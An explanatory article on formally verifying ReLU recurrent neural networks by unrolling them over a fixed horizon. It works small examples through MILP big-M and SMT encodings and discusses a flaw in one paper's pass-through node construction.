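# Verifying recurrent neural networks by unrolling them over a fixed number of steps

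## What does it mean to verify a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time and carries the result of each step into the next. RNNs have been used in machine translation, speaker recognition and health applications, where the right output at one moment depends on what came before. Verifying a network means either proving that no input in a specified set makes it violate a specified property, or finding an input that does. Unlike testing, which can only try finitely many inputs, a proof covers every input in the set, even if the set is a continuous range with infinitely many points.

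Verifying a network requires a property that can be defined mathematically. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody has a mathematical definition of a correct translation or of a picture of a cat, so a proof that a network does its whole job is unrealistic. Narrower properties can be defined, such as robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the classification, or safety, which might require that a robot's controller never steer it into a wall. For a recurrent network, each property must also specify the number of steps over which it should hold. Without that number, it can be impossible for any algorithm to determine whether the property holds.

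### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a bias vector, and passes every entry of the result (the pre-activation, z) through an activation function. Much of the work on exact verification assumes the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces and therefore fits into linear constraints once one knows which piece applies. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give a small example with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. Written as a formula it is

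y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x).

An input of 4 gives 4, and an input of −10 gives 20. No values carry over from one evaluation to the next, so the same input always gives the same output.

A recurrent network differs in having a cell, which it applies again at every time step with the same weights:

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).

Here x_t is the input at step t, a vector of m numbers, and h_t is the hidden state, a vector of n numbers that the cell passes to the next step. W is the n × n weight matrix for the previous hidden state, U is the n × m weight matrix for the new input, and b is the bias. The sequence starts from a fixed h_0, usually all zeros, and an ordinary layer turns the hidden state into an output. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) use this form of the cell in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. Some definitions drop the bias,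 and Jacoby and colleagues describe "memory units" that store the old values. These small differences don't change the verification problem, but LSTM cells do, since they add multiplications and curved activation functions.

The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also suggest viewing a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states. The hidden state is the automaton's state, each input x_t is a letter, and the cell is the transition function.

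### The verification query

A verification query for a feed-forward network N consists of a condition P on the input, the network N, and a condition Q on the output. The task is to determine whether some input satisfies P and produces an output that satisfies Q. By convention, Q describes the *bad* outputs, so to prove a property, one uses its negation as Q and looks for a violation.

For the small network above, one claim to check is that x ≤ 5 guarantees y < 20. The query is whether some input with x ≤ 5 gives y ≥ 20. The input x = −10 does, and it is allowed because P puts no lower limit on x, so the query is satisfiable and the claim is false. A satisfiable query comes with a counterexample, a concrete input that anyone can run to see the failure. If no such input existed, the query would be unsatisfiable, which would prove the claim.

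A recurrent query adds a fourth part, the horizon T, which is the number of steps it covers. P may constrain the inputs x_1 to x_T, and Q may refer to the outputs at any of these steps. For example, a robustness query for a sequence classifier starts from a recorded sequence c_1, …, c_T that the network classifies correctly. P requires every entry of every x_t to be within 0.1 of the corresponding entry of c_t, and Q requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. If the query is satisfiable, some allowed input sequence violates the property. If it is unsatisfiable, the property holds for every allowed sequence up to step T, but it may still fail at later steps.

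There is a good reason to accept this limit: the problem is undecidable in general when the number of steps is unbounded. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with a ReLU cell and a sigmoid output, whether some string of *any* length receives a score of at least one half. The proof builds networks that simulate probabilistic finite automata, machines that move between states at random, for which the corresponding question has long been known to be undecidable. The difficulty comes from the unbounded length rather than the sigmoid output, since a sigmoid reaches one half exactly when its argument reaches zero, which is a linear condition. With T fixed, one copy of the cell per step gives an equivalent feed-forward network, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes. For ReLU networks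 of that kind with linear conditions P and Q, the query is decidable but NP-complete, so the worst cases take a lot of computation.

### A network with one neuron

Jacoby and colleagues use a recurrent network small enough to check by hand. It has one input and one hidden neuron, both weights are 1, the bias is 0, and the output simply equals the hidden state:

h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0.

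On the input sequence 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3 it runs as follows.

| Step t | Input x_t | Old state h_{t-1} | Pre-activation z_t | New state h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The network keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. At step 4 the total would have been −2, so the ReLU sets it to 0.

Now let every input lie anywhere in [−3, 3] and set T = 5. Can the output reach 16 at some step? The query has P: −3 ≤ x_t ≤ 3 for each t from 1 to 5, and Q: h_t ≥ 16 for at least one of those t. Since h_{t-1} is never negative, adding x_t and cutting off at zero can raise it by at most ReLU(x_t):

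h_t ≤ h_{t-1} + ReLU(x_t) ≤ h_{t-1} + 3.

Starting from h_0 = 0 and applying this t times gives h_t ≤ 3t. The bound is 15 at step 5 and lower at earlier steps, so h_t stays below 16 through step 5 and the query is unsatisfiable.

The bound is also tight. Five inputs of 3 produce the outputs 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, so lowering the threshold from 16 to 15 makes the query satisfiable, with those inputs as the counterexample. Keeping the threshold at 16 but raising the horizon from 5 to 6 also makes it satisfiable, because a sixth input of 3 brings the output to 18. The guarantee that the output stays below 16 therefore holds only for the first five steps.

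The argument depended heavily on the network's simplicity. If the recurrent weight were 2 instead of 1, the largest possible output would be 3, 9 and then 21, passing the threshold at step 3. With dozens of neurons whose weights have mixed signs, increasing one neuron's value can decrease another's, and there is no simple formula like 3t for the largest output. In such cases, one uses a solver to answer the query.

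### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property in the class it handles. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound.

Interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, is a less trivial example of a sound but incomplete method. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) with x in [−5, 5], the first term lies between 0 and 5 and the second between 0 and 10, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 15 for y. This bound is correct, but the actual maximum is 10 because the two terms are never positive together. Interval arithmetic therefore can't prove that y < 12, although it is true, because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x.

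Albarghouthi also applies "sound" and "complete" to the constraints that describe a network. An encoding is sound if it includes all of the network's behaviours, and complete if it adds none that the network lacks. An "unsatisfiable" result is a proof if the encoding is sound, but a "satisfiable" result is guaranteed to give a real counterexample only if the encoding is complete, because an encoding that is only sound may return an assignment that no run of the network could produce. The choice between sound-only and complete methods still arises in recent work on recurrent networks. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) contrasts abstractions built from intervals or polyhedra, which scale, with SMT and MILP solvers, which reason more completely but scale less well.

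For recurrent networks, completeness always applies only up to a fixed number of steps. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) claim a sound and complete procedure, where "complete" means complete for executions of bounded length.

### What the solvers take and return

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver takes a list of linear equations and inequalities over variables, some real-valued and some limited to whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. It returns values that satisfy the whole list, or reports that none exist. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula that uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine basic statements, such as linear inequalities over real variables. It likewise returns a satisfying assignment or reports "unsatisfiable". Albarghouthi notes that the two problems are equivalent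 for linear real arithmetic. MILP has no "or", but a variable restricted to 0 and 1 can encode one. SMT solvers are more flexible because they can combine arithmetic with other theories, such as a theory of text strings when ordinary code prepares the network's input. For either kind of solver, the constraints usually describe the network as if it computed with real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded machine numbers. Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network verified over the reals may therefore fail to be robust in its bit-level behaviour.

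### Three kinds of bounded property

Some properties concern only the **final output**. A spam filter classifies a message after processing all of it, so only the score after the last word matters. Akintunde and colleagues define the output of an RNN as a function of the last hidden state. The query then has a single bad condition, on the output at step T, and the intermediate hidden states matter only through their effect on that output.

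Other properties concern the output **at every step**. The one-neuron query was of this type, since an output of 16 at any step would have been a violation. The inputs 3, 3, −3, −3, −3 give the outputs 3, 6, 3, 0, 0, which satisfy "the final output is at most 5" but violate "the output is always at most 5". Negating a property about every step gives a disjunction: the output is bad at step 1, or at step 2, and so on up to T. A solver can take the whole disjunction at once. Alternatively, one can ask T separate questions about the final output, for sequences of length 1, 2, …, T, because later inputs cannot affect earlier outputs.

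The last kind concerns **an environment that the network controls**. Here the network is an agent in a closed loop: it observes the environment and acts, the action changes the environment, and the changed environment supplies the next observation. Akintunde and colleagues describe the environment by its set of states, a function that gives the agent's observation of each state, and a transition function that gives the next state from the current one and the action. They require the last two to be expressible (or closely approximable) by linear constraints. The property is about the environment's state and not about the network's output as such. Their language has two forms of statement:

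- after k steps, condition C holds;
- C₂ comes to hold within k steps, and C₁ holds until then.

Their example is a cart whose position on a track lies between 0 and 100. The cart must be at most 10 from its starting position after 5 steps. To check this, the verifier negates the requirement and searches for an allowed starting state from which the cart is more than 10 away at step 5.

The solver's free choices depend on the type of query. In an open-loop query, such as the one about 16, every x_t is free within its range. In a closed loop with a deterministic environment, only the starting state is free, and it determines everything afterwards. Hosseini and Lomuscio allow non-deterministic environments, where several next states may be possible, so the solver can also pick the least favourable one at each step.

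Checking the network in a closed loop with its environment can reveal faults that no inspection of single outputs would suggest. Suppose the one-neuron network controls a point on a line. At each step it observes the position p_{t-1}, and the environment then subtracts the output, so p_t = p_{t-1} − h_t. The point starts somewhere in [0, 10] and should never go below zero. From p_0 = 4, the first output is 4 and the point moves to 0. But the hidden state is still 4, so the network outputs 4 again at the second step and moves the point to −4. The point stays there because the observation −4 cancels the stored 4 and the output falls to zero. The property "the position is at least 0" holds after 1 step for every allowed start, but after 2 steps it fails for every start except 0. A controller without memory, with output ReLU(p_{t-1}), would have kept the point at 0 after the first step.

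Studies also differ in whether they cover open-loop or closed-loop systems. According to *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025), Akintunde and colleagues, and later Hosseini and Lomuscio, worked on closed loops with a single recurrent agent, while methods based on linear bounds or time-invariant over-approximations, including that of Jacoby and colleagues, addressed open-loop systems.

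## How does copying the cell produce an equivalent feed-forward network?

Once the horizon is fixed, the loop in a recurrent network runs a known number of times, T. Albarghouthi compares it to a program loop whose number of iterations one can work out from the input before running it. A programmer could replace such a loop with T copies of its body, and unrolling does the same with the cell. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* notes that unrolling is also common in training, during back-propagation, the step that computes how the error depends on each weight.

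### The construction

To unroll a network over T steps:

1. Make T copies of the cell, all with the same W, U and b.
2. Give copy t its own input x_t. The input of the whole unrolled network is then one long vector (x_1, …, x_T) with mT entries.
3. Feed the fixed h_0 into copy 1. After that, feed the hidden state from copy t into copy t+1, where the cell would have used its stored value.
4. Attach the output layer to the last copy.

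For the one-neuron network h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t) and T = 4, this gives a formula without a loop:

h_4 = ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(x_1) + x_2) + x_3) + x_4).

On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3, the ReLUs evaluate from the inside out to 0.5, 2, 1 and 0, the same values as in the recurrent network.

The copies share their weights, so unrolling adds no parameters and needs no retraining. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) point out that an unrolled network repeats the same transformation at each layer, whereas other feed-forward networks apply a different one. A verifier built for feed-forward networks treats the copies as T unrelated layers.

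Networks with several recurrent layers unroll in the same way. In the composition rule Hosseini and Lomuscio give, layer i at step t takes as input the output of layer i−1 at the same step and its own output from step t−1. The unrolled network is a grid with one copy of each layer per step. Every connection leads one layer up or one step forward, so there are no loops.

### Why the two networks agree

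Let g_t be the vector that copy t of the unrolled network produces, and let h_t be the hidden state of the recurrent network at step t on the same inputs. We can prove by induction that g_t = h_t for every t from 1 to T.

- At t = 1, both vectors are ReLU(W h_0 + U x_1 + b).
- Suppose g_t = h_t for some t < T. Then g_{t+1} = ReLU(W g_t + U x_{t+1} + b) = ReLU(W h_t + U x_{t+1} + b) = h_{t+1}.

Both networks then apply the same output layer to the same vector, so their outputs are equal too. The proof relies only on the ReLU being a function, so it would work for any other cell.

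The construction involves no approximation, so the query about the unrolled network is satisfiable exactly when the query about the recurrent network is. When the solver returns a counterexample of mT numbers, cutting it into T pieces gives an input sequence that makes the recurrent network fail.

### Why a layered network needs pass-through nodes

In the construction above, x_4 goes straight into copy 4. Whether a verifier accepts such a connection depends on its definition of a feed-forward network. Albarghouthi defines networks as directed acyclic graphs, whose arrows never form a cycle, so an input can connect to any copy. Akintunde and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which each node takes values only from the layer just before it. Jacoby and colleagues also define their networks in layers, but note in a footnote that one of their constructions departs from this definition by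 connecting an input to a later layer.

A skip connection is one that jumps over layers. Without skip connections, each layer must be wide enough to hold everything that later layers still need. *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* (2017) gives an example of how much narrower a network can be with them. One can replace a hidden layer of k neurons with k hidden layers of one neuron each, because skip connections let every neuron take the original input directly.

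In a layered unrolling, x_4 enters at the bottom with the other inputs, but only layer 4 uses it. Layers 1, 2 and 3 each need extra nodes, called pass-through nodes, which only carry later inputs forward unchanged.

### Input on Start and Input on Demand

Akintunde and colleagues give two layered constructions, which differ in what the pass-through nodes hold. Both assume h_0 = 0 and no bias. The matrices below are written for column vectors to match the earlier form of the cell.

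*Input on Start* multiplies all inputs by U in the first layer, so the weight matrix of layer 1 has T copies of U along its diagonal:

```
A_1 = [ U  0  ...  0 ]
      [ 0  U  ...  0 ]
      [ .  .  ...  . ]
      [ 0  0  ...  U ]
```

This gives U x_1, …, U x_T. Applying the ReLU to U x_1 gives h_1, and the other vectors wait. Each layer t from 2 to T receives (h_{t-1}, U x_t, …, U x_T) and has the matrix

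```
A_t = [ W  I  0 ]
      [ 0  0  I ]
```

The top row adds W h_{t-1} to U x_t, and the ReLU turns the sum into h_t. The bottom row passes the vectors not yet used, U x_{t+1} to U x_T, to the next layer. The last layer has no bottom row.

*Input on Demand* carries the raw inputs and multiplies each one by U only in the layer that uses it:

```
B_1 = [ U  0 ]        B_t = [ W  U  0 ]
      [ 0  I ]              [ 0  0  I ]
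```

Layer t receives (h_{t-1}, x_t, …, x_T). The top row computes W h_{t-1} + U x_t, and the bottom row passes on x_{t+1}, …, x_T. In both constructions, a final layer applies the output weights to h_T. If the network has a bias b, each layer adds it to the pre-activations of the cell's own neurons but not to the pass-through nodes.

The paper's definitions contain an error in the block sizes from layer 2 on. For Input on Demand, they leave room for T − t − 1 waiting inputs after layer t, but there are T − t. Their formula would give −1 inputs at the last layer. For Input on Start, the identity block is also one step too small. The matrices above use the corrected sizes.

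Layer t has n neurons belonging to the cell, plus n(T − t) pass-through nodes with Input on Start or m(T − t) with Input on Demand. Akintunde and colleagues illustrate the constructions with T = 4, m = 2 and n = 3, which gives these widths (cell neurons + pass-through nodes):

| Layer | Input on Start | Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 2 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
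| 4 | 3 | 3 |

Input on Demand is narrower here because a raw input has two entries, while a transformed one has three. Input on Start is narrower when inputs are larger than the hidden state. If each word of a text is a vector of 100 numbers and the cell has 20 hidden units, Input on Start carries 20 numbers for each waiting word, while Input on Demand carries 100. The pendulum controller that Akintunde and colleagues tested had m = 2 and n = 16, so Input on Demand gives the narrower network.

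### A gap in the equivalence proof

Akintunde and colleagues state as a theorem that the Input on Start network gives the same output as the recurrent network on every sequence of length T, and state the same for Input on Demand. Their proof sketch relies on the output of layer t equalling h_t, but only the first n entries of that output are h_t. The rest are inputs waiting to be used, and the induction must cover them too. For Input on Demand, the induction hypothesis should be that layer t outputs exactly (h_t, x_{t+1}, …, x_T).

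This fuller claim fails if we take the paper's definitions literally. Akintunde and colleagues consider only hidden layers with ReLU activations, where each node's value is the output of its ReLU. They describe the waiting inputs as passing through "unchanged", but a ReLU changes every negative number to 0.

The example one-neuron network has an input weight of 1, so Input on Start and Input on Demand give the same unrolled network. Its layers produce the following values for the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, and −3.

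| Layer | Pass-through nodes without ReLU | Pass-through nodes with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h_1 = 0.5; waiting: 1.5, −1, −3 | h_1 = 0.5; waiting: 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | h_2 = 2; waiting: −1, −3 | h_2 = 2; waiting: 0, 0 |
| 3 | h_3 = 1; waiting: −3 | h_3 = 2; waiting: 0 |
| 4 | h_4 = 0 | h_4 = 2 |

With the ReLUs, the network gives 2 at steps 3 and 4, where the recurrent network gives 1 and 0.

An error like this can make a verifier unsound. For example, with T = 2, x_1 in [1, 3] and x_2 in [−3, 3], the final output is not always at least 1, because the inputs 1 and −3 give 0. But if a ReLU clips x_2 before it reaches layer 2, the second input can never lower the total, and a solver would report the false property as proved. Testing can easily miss this mistake. The earlier query, whether the output can reach 16 within five steps, has the same answer with or without clipping, because the largest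 outputs come from positive inputs.

Clipping doesn't change the waiting values if they are never negative. With Input on Demand, this holds for inputs such as pixel brightness between 0 and 1. With Input on Start, non-negative inputs are not enough, because negative weights in U can still make U x_t negative. The pendulum benchmark does involve negative values. Akintunde and colleagues report one counterexample that ends at an angle of −0.046 and an angular velocity of −0.472.

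The word "unchanged" suggests that Akintunde and colleagues intended the pass-through nodes to have no ReLU, in which case both theorems are correct. The definitions don't show how their tool, RNSVerify, handles these nodes, but anyone relying on it can check the source code, which Imperial College London offers for download.

### Carrying negative values correctly

The simplest fix is to use identity nodes, which output their weighted sum without an activation function. This matches the constructions exactly and keeps the widths in the table above, but the verifier must support different activation functions within one layer.

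If every hidden node must be a ReLU, one can carry each number as a pair, using the identity

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x = −3, the pair is 0 and 3, and 0 − 3 = −3. *The Median is Easier than it Looks* (2026) uses this identity to emulate skip connections, which takes two neurons of width per value. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) gives a version for vectors, a ReLU network with layer sizes d, 2d and d that reproduces any input with d entries. In an unrolled network, splitting each waiting input once, in layer 1, is enough. Both parts are then non-negative, so later ReLUs do not change them, and the layer that finally uses the input subtracts one part from the other. This doubles the number of pass-through nodes. In the example with T = 4, m = 2 and n = 3, the Input on Demand widths rise from 9, 7, 5 and 3 to 15, 11, 7 and 3.

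If the inputs have a known lower bound −B, a bias shift avoids the doubling. Layer 1 adds B to each waiting entry, which makes it non-negative, and the layer that uses the input subtracts B again. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) uses the same trick to replace a skip connection with ReLU units on a bounded set of inputs. For the one-neuron network with inputs in [−3, 3], B = 3 is enough. The inputs −1 and −3 then travel as 2 and 0, and the last two steps are

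h_3 = ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1 and h_4 = ReLU(1 + 0 − 3) = 0,

as they should be. Verification queries usually put bounds on their inputs anyway. Input on Start needs a lower bound on each entry of U x_t, which interval arithmetic can supply. In a closed loop, one also has to bound the observations that the environment can produce at later steps.

### Keeping the outputs at intermediate steps

An unrolled network needs only one output layer, on top of h_T, for a property of the final output. For a property about every step, one can attach a copy of the output layer to each copy of the cell, so that Q can refer to any of the outputs y_1, …, y_T.

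Some properties depend on several outputs, so they can't be expressed for a network that has only a final output. Zhang and colleagues study networks that perform a task from neuroscience, in which the subject watches moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right on average. They unroll the network over 110 steps and count its decision as 1 only if the last several outputs are all at least 0.5, and as −1 only if those outputs are all at most −0.5. For changes of mind, they define a property based on whether two consecutive outputs near the end can differ by more than 1.

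More complicated statements about time also reduce to conditions on single steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* gives the general expansion for "C₂ comes to hold within k steps, and C₁ holds until then". For k = 2, counting from step 0, it is true if at least one of these holds:

- C₂ holds at step 0;
- C₁ holds at step 0 and C₂ at step 1;
- C₁ holds at steps 0 and 1 and C₂ at step 2.

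In a strictly layered network, an early output has to pass through the later layers to reach the last one. It may be negative, so it would need one of the repairs above. The hidden state h_t is easier to carry because it came out of a ReLU and is never negative, so ordinary ReLU nodes can pass it on unchanged. The last layer then applies the output weights to each h_t.

Akintunde and colleagues instead add a new unrolling for each step, with one more copy of the cell each time. They do this because their closed loop needs an action from the agent at every step, but each unrolled network gives only a final output. This method is correct but repetitive, since the unrolling for the third action recomputes h_1 and h_2, which the shorter unrollings already contain.

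### Sequences shorter than T

Texts and recordings vary in length, so a useful guarantee often has to cover every length up to T. One can check each length separately or use a single unrolling with an output at every step. In the single unrolling, the output for a sequence of length k is y_k, and the copies after step k can be ignored. VeriVITAL's tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks*, for the verification tool NNV, covers robustness checks over sequences of varying length.

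Padding short sequences with zeros is riskier. Zeros at the start are harmless when h_0 = 0 and there is no bias, because the hidden state stays at 0 until the first real input arrives. With a bias b, the first zero changes the hidden state to ReLU(b), which is not 0 if any entry of b is positive. Zeros at the end can change the output even without a bias, because the cell keeps multiplying the hidden state by W. The one-neuron network is unaffected because its recurrent weight is 1, but with a weight of 2, each extra zero would double the output. If the deployed system pads its inputs, the query should use the same padding, with P fixing the added entries.

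Hosseini and Lomuscio list handling a varying number of steps as an advantage of their method over unrolling. This is true compared with the networks of Akintunde and colleagues, which must be rebuilt for each length. It matters less for an unrolling that keeps all its outputs, although a longer horizon still requires more copies. Hosseini and Lomuscio describe the hidden states reachable at step t in terms of those at step t−1 and encode this description directly as constraints, without building the feed-forward network. A constraint for step t can refer to x_t by name, so no pass-through nodes are necessary.

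## How is the unrolled network written as an MILP or SMT query?

Most of an unrolled ReLU network is linear. Each step has n linear equations for the pre-activations, z_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b. The input ranges in P are linear inequalities, and the bad condition Q usually consists of linear inequalities too. Only the ReLU is nonlinear, because its graph bends at zero. MILP and SMT solvers differ mainly in how they handle this bend.

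### One ReLU as four inequalities

Take one neuron, h = ReLU(z), and suppose z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l < 0 < u. The big-M encoding adds a binary variable d, which is 1 if the neuron passes z on and 0 if it outputs zero:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·d
h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)
d is 0 or 1
```

The inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z hold for every ReLU, since the larger of 0 and z is never below either of them. They stop h from being too small. The two inequalities with d stop it from being too large:

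- If d = 1, then h ≤ u·d becomes h ≤ u, which excludes nothing, and the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. With h ≥ z, this gives h = z. Since h ≥ 0, this case is possible only if z ≥ 0.
- If d = 0, then h ≤ u·d becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. Since h ≥ z, this case is possible only if z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is at least l.

At z = 0, both values of d are allowed, and both give h = 0. The five lines therefore describe the ReLU exactly on [l, u]. A constant large enough to switch a constraint off, as u and −l are here, is traditionally called a "big M".

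The bounds l and u must be correct. If z can reach 3 but the encoding uses u = 2, the constraints exclude every run in which z is above 2, and the solver may report a false property as proved. If l ≥ 0, then h = z, and if u ≤ 0, then h = 0, so neither case needs the binary variable d. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need it, and their number can grow quickly with the horizon.

### Why loose bounds make the query harder

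Overly wide bounds leave the encoding exact but weaken the relaxation that an MILP solver relies on. The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the query into a linear program that it can solve quickly. If the linear program has no solution, the original query has none either.

To see what the relaxation allows, we can eliminate d. The inequality h ≤ u·d requires d ≥ h/u. Since l is negative, the last inequality leaves the most room for h when d is as small as possible, so we substitute d = h/u:

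h ≤ z − l + l·h/u, which rearranges to h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this upper bound on h describes a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) builds a verifier around the same triangle. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any h up to −l·u/(u − l). This limit is 1.5 for the bounds [−3, 3] and 15 for [−30, 30].

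Ehlers computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic and then tightens them. For each neuron, a linear program finds the smallest and largest values that the triangles and the query's conditions allow. The new bounds give smaller triangles, so one can repeat the process. This is especially useful in an unrolled network, where the bounds on z_t depend on those on h_{t-1}, so any slack at an early step carries over to later ones.

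### A two-step query in full

For the one-neuron network h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0, T = 2 and inputs in [−3, 3], the bounds are easy to work out. Since z_1 = x_1, it lies in [−3, 3], and h_1 lies in [0, 3]. Adding x_2 puts z_2 in [−3, 6]. The complete list of constraints is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | −3 ≤ x_1 ≤ 3 | −3 ≤ x_2 ≤ 3 |
| Pre-activation | z_1 = x_1 | z_2 = h_1 + x_2 |
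| ReLU, from below | h_1 ≥ 0 and h_1 ≥ z_1 | h_2 ≥ 0 and h_2 ≥ z_2 |
| ReLU, from above | h_1 ≤ 3d_1 and h_1 ≤ z_1 + 3(1 − d_1) | h_2 ≤ 6d_2 and h_2 ≤ z_2 + 3(1 − d_2) |
| Binary variable | d_1 is 0 or 1 | d_2 is 0 or 1 |

The two steps share only the variable h_1. The constraints of step 1 relate it to x_1, and it appears again in the equation for z_2. With n hidden units, the steps share n variables, and each equation of step 2 can contain all of them. For a longer horizon, each additional step adds a column. For example, h_2 appears in the equation for z_3.

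Adding the bad condition h_2 ≥ 7 makes the query unsatisfiable, because the constraints h_2 ≤ 6d_2 and d_2 ≤ 1 imply h_2 ≤ 6. The relaxation is enough to show this.

With h_2 ≥ 5 instead, the query is satisfiable. The inputs (3, 3) give z_1 = h_1 = 3 and z_2 = h_2 = 6, and these values satisfy every line of the table when d_1 = d_2 = 1. All allowed inputs with x_1 + x_2 ≥ 5 violate the property, and the solver may return any of them.

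The relaxation alone could not have settled this second query. One of its solutions has x_1 = 0, h_1 = 1.5, x_2 = 3 and h_2 = 5, with d_1 = 1/2 and d_2 = 5/6. But the real network outputs 3 on the inputs (0, 3), so this solution is not a counterexample. When an MILP solver gets fractional values like these, it uses branch and bound, which picks a binary variable and solves two smaller problems, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1.

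Loose bounds lead to more branching. With bounds of [−30, 30] for both neurons, the relaxation would allow h_1 = 16.5 and h_2 = 24.75 on the inputs (3, 3), where the true values are 3 and 6, so it could no longer rule out h_2 ≥ 7. Fixing d_1 wouldn't be enough, because the relaxation would still allow h_2 to reach 18 with d_1 = 1 and 16.5 with d_1 = 0. Unless the solver found better bounds itself, it would have to branch on both variables, whereas the query needs no branching with the correct bounds.

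### The same query in an SMT solver

An SMT solver can take each ReLU directly as a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

This formula needs no bounds or numerical binary variables. The solver combines a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which assigns a case to each neuron, with an arithmetic solver, which checks whether any real numbers satisfy the resulting linear constraints. If none do, the SAT solver records a conflict clause, a rule that excludes the failed combination of cases from the rest of the search.

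For h_2 ≥ 7, the search might start with the zero case for the second neuron. This gives h_2 = 0, which contradicts h_2 ≥ 7 in either case for the first neuron, so the conflict clause "the second neuron is active" removes two of the four combinations. In the remaining two, h_2 = h_1 + x_2, and since x_2 is at most 3, h_1 must be at least 4. But h_1 is 0 in the first neuron's zero case and x_1, which is at most 3, in its active case, so the query is unsatisfiable.

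Short conflict clauses save the most work because they exclude more combinations. To find them, Ehlers adds a slack variable to the constraints of each chosen case. The slack allows the constraints to be violated at a penalty, and a linear program minimises the total penalty. Neurons with zero slack did not contribute to the conflict. The method then forces the largest slack to zero and repeats.

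The straightforward SMT encoding performs poorly on networks of realistic size because, as Ehlers notes, general-purpose solvers have to go through many combinations of cases. His triangle constraints can help, since they often rule out a partial combination before the SAT solver has decided the remaining neurons. His verifier runs this check whenever the SAT solver is about to branch.

### Delaying the splits

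Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) and its successor Marabou avoid many case splits by postponing them. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It treats z and h as separate variables that may at first violate the ReLU constraints, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only after repeated repairs to that neuron fail.

The query h_2 ≥ 5 shows how this can work without any splits:

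1. Start with x_1 = z_1 = h_1 = 0, x_2 = z_2 = 0 and h_2 = 5. All linear constraints hold, but the second ReLU is broken, because z_2 = 0 should give h_2 = 0.
2. Repair it by raising z_2 to 5. Since z_2 = h_1 + x_2, this can be done with x_2 = 3 and h_1 = 2. Now the first ReLU is broken, because z_1 is still 0.
3. Repair it by raising x_1, and with it z_1, to 2. Both ReLUs now hold, and (2, 3) is a counterexample with an output of exactly 5.

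The repairs can't succeed for h_2 ≥ 7, because the second ReLU would require h_1 ≥ 4 and the first would then require x_1 ≥ 4, which is outside the allowed range. The solver finds this contradiction from bounds on h_1 or, if those aren't enough, by splitting. According to Ehlers, Reluplex scaled orders of magnitude better than the general SMT solvers MathSAT and Yices on such queries.

An MILP solver and an SMT solver must agree on whether a query is satisfiable, but they may return different counterexamples. An MILP solver can also maximise h_2 instead of testing a threshold. The maximum here is 6, which is enough to decide both queries.

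Some current verifiers combine the two approaches. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NeuralSAT has the two-part design of an SMT solver but solves its linear programs with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. The same report lists α,β-CROWN, which mostly propagates linear bounds through the network on a GPU and branches where they are too loose. It uses a mixed-integer formulation only for smaller networks.

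### Negated properties and "at some step"

The negation of "the output stays below 5 at every step" is a disjunction over the steps, which for T = 2 is

h_1 ≥ 5 or h_2 ≥ 5.

An SMT solver accepts this line as it is. For an MILP solver, one adds a binary variable s_t for each step, which marks the step where the violation happens:

```
s_1 + s_2 ≥ 1
h_1 ≥ 5·s_1
h_2 ≥ 5·s_2
```

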